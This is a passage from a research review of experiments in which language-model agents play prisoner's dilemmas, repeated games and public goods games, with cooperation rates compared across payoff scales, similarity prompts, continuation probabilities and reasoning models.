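The 144 types record only how the players rank the outcomes, so a game's type, like its harmony, doesn't depend on the overall size of the payoffs. In theory, the players' choices shouldn't either. If you multiply all the payoffs by 10, defecting gains 20 points instead of 2 against a cooperator and 10 instead of 1 against a defector, so defecting is still better in both cases. More generally, multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number λ doesn't change which action has the higher expected payoff, so best replies and equilibria stay the same. People might think harder about a choice when more money is involved, but a model instructed to maximise points has no obvious reason to play differently.

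*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respect this rule. The study has more than one published version, with different models and conclusions. In the latest, two copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma told as a story about prison sentences. The researchers used ten values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Five models played 2,000 games each.

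The numbers in the prompt are penalties that the players should keep low, so it is easy to mistake one action for the other. At λ = 1 they are:

| | Other chooses B | Other chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose B** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **You choose A** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

Option A gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player does, so A is defection. Both players do better if both choose B than if both choose A, so B is cooperation. Subtracting every penalty from 10 gives an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, and harmony is −0.69 at every scale.

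The next table gives each model's cooperation rate in percent, averaged over languages and instructions. The last column covers all ten scales.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 37.1 to 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 43.8 to 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 to 87.2 |
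| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 39.9 to 49.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 27.4 to 91.0 |

All five models' cooperation varied across the payoff scales more than chance would explain, but not all in the same direction. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while Qwen cooperated somewhat less. Differences in how individual models responded to scale account for 18% of the variation between conditions, and their shared response accounts for 6%. Without Grok, the shared response accounts for less than 1%.

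It is tempting to read Grok's row as a model that takes bigger stakes more seriously. The scales missing from the table make that unlikely. Grok's cooperation rate was 82% at λ = 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 81% at 1, and it dropped to 65% at 100 between two values near 87%. A response to stakes should be smoother than that. The direction could also depend on the language. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose from 45% to 86% in English and fell from 75% to 55% in French. (Comparing overall levels between languages is riskier, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward.)

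For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the effect of being told they were cooperative or selfish reversed when payoffs were small. At λ = 0.25 and above, Claude cooperated 16 to 28 percentage points more when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. At 0.01 and 0.1, where no number in the matrix exceeds 1, it cooperated 21 and 23 points less. Gemini went from cooperating 12 to 31 points more at the higher values of λ to 34 and 58 points less at the two lower ones. Claude's row in the table looks almost flat because it averages the two instructions, whose effects offset each other.

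Qwen and Grok cooperated less when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, at every payoff scale. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Huynh and colleagues think the prison story may be the cause, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. That may well be right for Qwen and Grok, but the story is the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why Claude and Gemini showed the reversal only when the payoffs were small.

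Models may handle fractions differently because payoffs below 1 are rare in their training text. Alternatively, the unchanging parts of the prompt, such as the story and the instruction, may influence models more when the numbers look trivial. The number of decimal places is a less likely explanation, because in a small check on Gemini, adding a third decimal place without changing the value moved cooperation by about 1 point at most. The effect often appeared in the first round, when the models had seen only the prompt. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 points between scales.

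### The evolutionary baseline and the changed conclusion

Huynh and colleagues compared the models with a simulated population of 100 players. Each player follows one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Players occasionally compare payoffs in pairs and may switch to the other's rule. The probability of switching is

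$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\lambda\Delta}}$$

where Δ is how much more the other player's rule earns at λ = 1, and β, set to 0.1, is how strongly players respond to payoffs. If the other rule earns 2 points more, the probability is 55% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 10. At λ = 0.01 it is almost exactly 50%, so copying is close to random.

With a 5% chance of error in each move, the long-run share of always-defect rises from 27% at a payoff scale of λ = 0.01 to 61% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 10. Scaling the payoffs doesn't change the best replies, but these players copy imperfectly, and larger payoff differences make them copy the more profitable strategy more reliably.

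Among the language models as a group, by contrast, the share of players whose moves most resembled always-defect fell from 44% at the smallest payoff scale to 28% at the largest. An earlier version of the study found a similar contrast, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all cooperating more at λ = 1 and 10 than at 0.1. At the time, Huynh and colleagues concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative, and attributed this to alignment training and to human-like reasoning learned from text.

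They no longer draw that conclusion. With newer models and more scales, they find no common direction, and they attribute most of the pooled fall in defection to GPT and Grok. They also now treat the gap between the models and the baseline as descriptive. This seems right, because the simulated players change their rules in response to what they earn, while a language model responds to a prompt and isn't changed by the game.

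### Raising the benefit of cooperation

Scaling multiplies both the points you lose by cooperating and the points the other player gains. Kundu and colleagues raised only the other player's gain. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always loses you 1 point, while the other player gains 2 points in the first version, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. Harmony rises from −0.80 to −0.38 and then −0.20, but a selfish player in a single round still loses 1 point by cooperating. The larger gain matters to that player only if cooperating makes the other player more likely to cooperate too, or is at least a sign that they will.

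Being built on the same model may give agents such a sign. If you knew that the other player would decide exactly as you do, cooperating would earn you 2 and defecting 1. Evidential decision theory then recommends cooperating, because your choice is evidence of the other player's, while causal decision theory recommends defecting, because your choice does not cause theirs. Kundu and colleagues asked what models do when the players are similar only to some degree.

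In this first experiment, each model was told that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. These percentages did not come from any measurement. The message defined similarity as similarity in how the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. The models were also told that both agents were independently maximising their own points and had the same information. One control condition left similarity out, and the other described the score as unavailable. Each condition had ten samples per model.

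Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to 0%. GPT-4o kept choosing largely at random, though its cooperation rose slowly.

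Suppose the other player does whatever you do with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so a model should switch to cooperating when *b* is above 50%. In the versions tested here, this threshold equals the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains. Scaling all the payoffs multiplies both amounts by the same factor and leaves the threshold unchanged, while increasing only the other player's gain lowers it.

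| Version | T, R, P, S | Predicted threshold | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | Most reached full cooperation at 60–80% |
| All payoffs × 3 | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 50% | No qualitative change |
| All payoffs × 10 | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 50% | No qualitative change |
| Benefit raised to 5 | 6, 5, 1, 0 | 20% | Most switched at much lower similarity |
| Benefit raised to 10 | 11, 10, 1, 0 | 10% | Most switched at much lower similarity |
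| Rankings without numbers | none | undefined | Similar pattern, with less cooperation in the transition |

Kundu and colleagues ran these variations on five models. With the higher benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10–30%. Claude cooperated more at lower similarity levels, but its cooperation still dropped near 100% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour did not change. When the prompt contained only rankings, the models usually made up numbers to fit them, most often the standard payoffs.

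The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. At every level of similarity, they focused heavily on maximising their own payoff and rarely showed concern for the total payoff. As similarity rose, they argued more often that similar players will decide alike. More reasoning also brought Gemini's choices closer to the formula, with an abrupt switch around 50%.

However, some of the cooperation looks like a response to the word "similar". Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the message described the score as unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues expressed the score as a percentage of *difference* instead, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude not at all. In another experiment, the models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated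 about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

Real similarity scores produced mixed results. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on existing tests, then showed them the score before they played a game in which mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score came from a test of moral choices, but only 1.02 when it came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models' answers often differed. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged their similarity themselves, they rated it much higher, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

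Similarity also had less effect with more players. In a three-player public goods game, Claude never cooperated, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates. In the stag hunt, where models already tended to cooperate, the main effect was that low similarity scores reduced cooperation. In chicken, Gemma drove straight every time at 0% similarity, apparently because a completely different player could be expected to swerve.

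### Why the two studies disagree about scaling

The results of Kundu and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kundu and colleagues describe their models as robust to the exact payoffs, while Huynh and colleagues warn that a cooperation rate measured at one scale may not hold at another. But Kundu and colleagues only made the payoffs larger, by factors of 3 and 10, and most of the changes Huynh and colleagues found were at or below λ = 1. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, cooperation in the Huynh experiment varied by only 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. With ten samples per condition, Kundu and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size.

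The choice of models matters too. Grok 4.20, the model most sensitive to scale, was in the first similarity experiment but not in the one that changed the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model that both studies tested at different scales, and its cooperation rate varied by just 3 percentage points between λ = 1 and λ = 10.

The two studies also differed greatly in how much the models could reason before choosing. Kundu and colleagues let them reason in writing, and many calculated expected payoffs, where a factor common to all the payoffs cancels out. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, the models produced about two tokens per decision, enough to name an option but not to calculate anything. They also had to interpret a story, a personality and penalties, whereas the models in Kundu and colleagues' study were given plain points and told to maximise them.

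Reasoning seems the most likely of these to matter, because a model that does the arithmetic is unlikely to be swayed by how large the numbers look. But neither study varied reasoning and scale together. An easy test would be to run Grok 4.20 at λ = 0.01 with and without written reasoning, on otherwise identical prompts.

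## Repeated play: how future rounds change the incentive to compete

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting can't make the other player treat you worse later. If the two of you will probably play again, a partner who remembers your defection may defect against you in the next round. Your choice now can therefore affect your later payoffs, even though the payoff matrix for each round stays the same.

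### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Your partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until you defect and then defecting for the rest of the game.

Such a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. If you always cooperate, you earn R in each round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). If you always defect, you earn T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

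$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If you defect, you gain 2 points now and lose 2 in each later round, so defecting raises your expected total only if you expect fewer than one later round. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of what game theorists call a folk theorem. If another round is likely enough, players can sustain in equilibrium any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. But permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players without guaranteeing it.

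### The repeated game as a stag hunt

To see what has happened to the payoffs, treat the whole repeated game as one choice between two strategies, "cooperate until betrayed" (grim trigger) and "always defect". With δ = 0.75 the game lasts four rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate until betrayed** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
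| **You always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Two cooperators each earn 3 points per round for four rounds. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5, then both get 1 in each of the remaining three rounds.

The repeated game is a stag hunt, in which your best reply is to match the other player's strategy. If they cooperate until betrayed, you earn 12 points by doing the same and 8 by always defecting. If they always defect, you earn 4 points by always defecting and 3 by cooperating until betrayed. Own control, the average effect of your choice on your own payoff, favoured defecting by 1.5 points in the single round and now favours cooperating by 1.5 points. Harmony rises from −0.69 to +0.51 (25.75/50.75).

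The next table repeats the calculation for other continuation probabilities. The last column shows how confident you would need to be that the other player will cooperate until betrayed for you to do better by doing the same.

| δ | Both cooperate | You cooperate, other defects | You defect, other cooperates | Both defect | Harmony | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.69 | Never pays |
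| 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 | −0.55 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −0.20 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | +0.51 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | +0.91 | 6% |

Above the threshold, the value of the future still matters, because a longer future makes it worth trusting a less reliable partner. The exact harmony figures deserve less weight, since they depend on which strategies we list. Adding tit-for-tat, which plays the same as grim trigger against these two strategies, raises harmony at δ = 0.75 from +0.51 to +0.61.

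Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analyse an experiment in which 394 students picked one of ten complete strategies for each of 25 repeated games. After each round, the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing, and both grim trigger and always-defect were equilibria. The students also reported what they expected others to pick. Two students might both choose always-defect, one expecting others to defect and the second expecting them to choose at random. Most experiments on language models record moves but not beliefs, so they can't distinguish these cases.

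### Why a known last round matters

If both players know that the game lasts exactly four rounds, the two strategies earn the same totals as before (12, 3, 8 and 4). But players can now use a third strategy, cooperating for three rounds and defecting in the fourth. Against grim trigger, it earns 3 × 3 + 5 = 14, more than the 12 from cooperating throughout.

The other player can work this out as well. If you will both defect in round 4 whatever happens, nothing you do in round 3 can change that, so you should defect in round 3 too. The same argument applies to round 2 and then to round 1. This reasoning, called backward induction, leads selfish players to defect from the first round, however long the game is, if they all know that the others reason this way. If players know only the probability that the game will continue, they have no known last round from which to start the argument.

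Researchers can easily judge cooperation in repeated games against the wrong benchmark. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation of 89–95% through 15 rounds with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. It also corrects an earlier draft, which had described the game as having a known maximum number of rounds. The experimenters had never told the models this maximum, so sustained cooperation could be an equilibrium and was not evidence that the models had failed at backward induction.

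### Do models respond to the chance of another round?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of the game ending in a series of tournaments with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Each tournament began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 players. Everyone played everyone, higher-scoring players gained copies at the expense of the others, and this repeated for five phases. The prompt included the payoffs, the history, the chance of ending and an instruction to give a reason before each move. The table gives cooperation rates for the language models, which are now several generations old.

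| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Only the last column, with δ = 0.25, is below the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating there, and grew from 2 players in the population to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and had died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance of ending but chose to cooperate because this might build trust. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96% of the time, but it played only at a 10% chance of ending, so we can't tell whether it would have adjusted to a higher one.

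Gemini clearly responded to the chance of future rounds, but it doesn't seem to have calculated the threshold. At a 25% chance of ending, cooperating with a reciprocating partner still has a higher expected payoff than defecting. Yet in a sample of its explanations from that tournament, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 82% when it didn't. It seems to have treated any sizeable chance of ending as a reason to defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents shifted as the population evolved, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

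*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people by repeating a well-known human experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. Some games had a fixed number of rounds, while others continued after each round with a probability that gave the same expected length. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which puts the threshold at 0.54. The model figures are averages across six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025.

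| Expected rounds | People, fixed length | People, chance of continuing | Models, fixed length | Models, chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 0) | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 (δ = 0.5) | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 (δ = 0.75) | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

A continuation probability of zero and a fixed length of one round describe the same game. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a probability. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.75, across the threshold, did not change how often the models cooperated. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to the mention of future rounds and not to how likely those rounds are.

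The two Claude models account for most of the average gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time in a game of exactly one round and 100% of the time when the chance of a second round was zero. None of the other four models differed by more than 10 points between the two conditions. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering, and they defected over 95% of the time even at δ = 0.75. They may have overlooked the value of future rounds, or they may have expected their partners to defect, in which case defecting was the best reply.

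More recent models do behave differently when a game is repeated. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The more recent of these defected in single rounds. When there was an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, the six models achieved on average 59% of the possible gain from mutual cooperation. Under contracts, they averaged 80% of that gain. Their written reasoning mostly justified cooperation by self-interest, which suggests that they accounted for how cooperating now would affect later payoffs.

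Changing the continuation probability to 0.7 or 0.9 had no clear effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for sustaining cooperation in that game is 0.5, so a player who had worked it out would also see cooperation as sustainable at all three values. The result is therefore not further evidence that models ignore the probability. A better test would include values above and below the threshold.

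The evidence from wider ranges is mixed:

- Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, found that a frontier language model cooperated almost all the time at both 0.5 and 0.9. Simple programs that learned from their payoffs went from 4% to 32%. Liu ran the language model only three times per condition.
- *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now and plays the same role as δ in the formula. In a game where one player can pay to help another, most models cooperated more as it rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially the reasoning models.
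- *Coopshift* (2026) showed models the same scripted history and told them either that this was the final round or that another was 99% likely. On average, the promise of a future raised cooperation in a shared-resource game and barely changed it in a public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, where naming a high price is the cooperative choice, it led models to name lower ones.

Cooperation can also change while the value of future rounds stays the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) held the chance of another round at 99% and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Some models cooperated less when they could see longer histories.

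### The last round

A known last round shows more clearly than a probability of further play whether a player cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. Such a player should stop cooperating in the last round, while one that simply copies its partner should keep cooperating if its partner has.

In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9 and dropped to 0% in round 10. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat. It earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Full backward induction would instead mean defecting from the start, which Gemini 3 Pro usually didn't do.

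Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time at first and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, the last round. People cooperate in only 10–20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The decline may not have been a response to the approaching end at all, because Claude was playing fixed programs, some of them hostile, and mostly copied each one's previous move. Its usual rates of cooperating after cooperation and after defection would produce 57% if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9.

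Liu gives a more sceptical explanation of why some models defect at the end. In Liu's experiment, the frontier model's last-round defection was large when the prompt named the game and its actions, but disappeared when the same game had no name and neutral labels. Liu concludes that the model had recognised a famous game instead of reasoning about how many rounds were left. This can't explain every model's defection, because Affonso also used neutral letters and Gemini 3 Pro still defected every time in round 10. Smaller models may be more limited. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest instruction-tuned model cooperated more in open-ended games than in games of fixed length, but even it didn't defect in a known last round.

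### Reasoning and non-reasoning models over twenty rounds

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models in a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The older, non-reasoning models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Their partners were programs. A generous program rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating and made sure of never earning less. The prompt also gave each partner a reputation, and a picture of a face showed its reaction to each round.

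The three reasoning models had similar overall cooperation rates, between 52% and 57%. As a group, they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They differed in the last round with a generous partner, when Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if its partner had a good reputation, and otherwise took the partner's facial expressions into account.

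GPT-5.2 cooperated only while future rounds remained, whereas Claude kept reciprocating to the end. Gemini's behaviour is harder to reconcile with Affonso's result, in which Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a last round. One obvious difference among many is that Affonso gave the models bare payoffs, while de Melo and colleagues gave them a partner with a reputation and a face. If that difference is the cause, a model's last-round behaviour depends a good deal on the setting.

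De Melo and colleagues also ran a control game in which cooperating always gave the player the higher payoff, so retaliating could only lose points. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that it was safer to defect again after a round of mutual defection, a familiar rule for repeated dilemmas that made no sense in this game. The reasoning models cooperated every time, which is good evidence that they looked at the payoffs before reciprocating. Longer reasoning may not be why they did better, though, because they also differ from the older models in size and training, and they still did better when de Melo and colleagues reduced the amount of thinking.

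### Reciprocity and beliefs about the partner

Good results in a tournament are weaker evidence of such understanding, because tit-for-tat does well without using the payoffs or the horizon. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani tested models against 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted a known 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models matched or beat the best classical strategies. Like those strategies, they tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it. But the paper doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of game, so we can't tell whether the models played differently when they knew which round was last.

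Some opponents also switched strategy in the middle of a game. The paper's table shows the best model adapting in 3.7 rounds and ten human players in 5.4, though elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people. After a switch, the model reportedly cooperated 67% of the time and earned 4.01. If the 4.01 is points per round, it is impossible with the payoffs used, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.66. I would put little weight on the comparison with people.

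The value of future rounds also depends on the partner. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used a 70% chance of another round. At that chance, a player facing tit-for-tat earns an average of 10 points by always cooperating, 9.8 by defecting every second round, and 7.3 by always defecting. Against a partner that always defects, cooperation earns nothing, however long the game lasts. Their DeepSeek model therefore had to identify its opponent before it could judge correctly what future rounds were worth.

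To follow this process, the researchers split the model's reasoning into sentences and measured, after each one, which type of opponent the model thought it faced and which action it favoured. Across 250 games, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. When the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate. In 95% of the rounds it ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. Because the 70% never varied, the experiment can't show whether the model would have responded to a different number.

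Changing partners is another way to test the effect of future rounds, because a partner you won't meet again can't reward or punish you. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares five small open models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. When partners changed, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini MoE's rose from 28% to 50%. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning about the difference.

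The newer models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when partners changed every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. They achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation with a fixed partner, 32% with changing partners, and only 23% when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. With changing partners, however, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if the prospect of future rounds encouraged cooperation.

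## Groups: public goods, shared resources and help that costs nothing

In a two-player game, a defection hurts one partner, who can respond in the next round. In a larger group, it takes a little from everyone, and anyone who retaliates by defecting also hurts the players who cooperated. Economists usually study this problem with the public goods game, the common-pot game mentioned earlier. The organiser multiplies the pot by *k* and divides it equally among the *n* players. If each player starts with an endowment *e* and player *i* contributes $c_i$, that player's payoff is

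$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

Each unit a player contributes returns *k/n* to that player, an amount economists call the marginal per capita return. Contributing loses the player money if *k/n* is below 1, but it raises the group's total if *k* is above 1, so the game is a social dilemma when *k* lies between 1 and *n*.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses four players, 20 credits each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each contributed credit returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 to every player, so the giver loses 0.6, the other three gain 1.2 between them, and the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes either all or nothing, your payoffs are:

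| | Others all contribute 20 | Others contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute 20** | 32 | 8 |
| **You contribute nothing** | 44 | 20 |

If you contribute, you lose 12 credits in both columns and the other players gain 24. Your loss doesn't depend on what the others do, so there is no joint control.

A larger group can make free-riding more tempting or leave the temptation unchanged. With eight players and the same multiplier, the return per credit drops to 0.2, and contributing everything loses you 16 credits. If the return stays at 0.4, the loss stays at 12. Affonso avoids this complication by keeping the group at four and varying the return, using values that include 0.8 and 0.5.

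### Thresholds and shared stocks

In a collective-risk dilemma, contributions matter only if the group reaches a target, whereas in a public goods game every unit contributed does the same amount of good. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) give six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

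Paying 20 each leaves every player with 20 for certain, while paying nothing leaves them with an average of 40(1 − *p*), so the group should pay only if *p* is above one half. But nobody paying is an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1, so at high risk the game resembles a stag hunt. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the pool is at 118 because you have paid 18 and everyone else 20. Paying 2 more leaves you with 20 units. Refusing leaves you with 22 units and a 90% chance of losing them, for an average of 2.2. If the pool were too far below the target to recover, paying 2 more would not reduce the risk.

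With a shared resource, what players take now also affects how much they can take later. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four players draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, a player earns a third of every dollar they take and a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. Taking a dollar instead of leaving it therefore gains the taker about 8 cents and costs each of the other three players 25 cents. The remaining money then doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

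### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, an agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Members of the sanctioning group could spend tokens from a second endowment of 20. Each token spent either reduced another member's tokens by three or increased them by one.

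If all seven agents join the same group, an agent that contributes everything ends up with 15.4 fewer tokens than if it had contributed nothing. One punishment token from each of the other six would take 18 tokens from a free-rider, enough to make free-riding unprofitable. But each agent would do better if the others paid for the punishment, so enforcement is itself a public good. The design follows an experiment with people that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006.

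| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | Near 0% in the final periods |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
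| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than any of the four conventional models. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. It correctly explained that, without sanctions, contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

I don't think this shows that reasoning causes free-riding. When o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run. The reasoning models also differed from the others in training and size. The prompts deliberately gave the agents no goal, so the results depend partly on the goal each model assumed.

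Contributions are also an incomplete measure of how well a group did. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Presumably its punishments destroyed more than its contributions created. Rewards do not change the group's total, because each one moves a token from one agent to another. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model in the table rewarded more often than it punished.

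In a newer study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models ended a public goods game contributing more than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less, so there was no general drift towards free-riding. Human contributions usually decline in these games, and the contributions of simulated players who matched what others gave fell from 48% of their endowment to 7%. Punishment backfired in this study. Agents bought it in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on it.

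### Do agents adapt to the risk?

If agents respond to incentives, their contributions in the collective-risk game should change as the risk passes 50%. Huynh and colleagues, several of whom also ran the payoff-scaling study described earlier, tested groups of six copies of a model at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average total each agent contributed, out of 40. The prompt for the last three columns used more neutral wording and said that the agent cared only about its own final cash payoff.

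| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% averaged | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% | Goal stated, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
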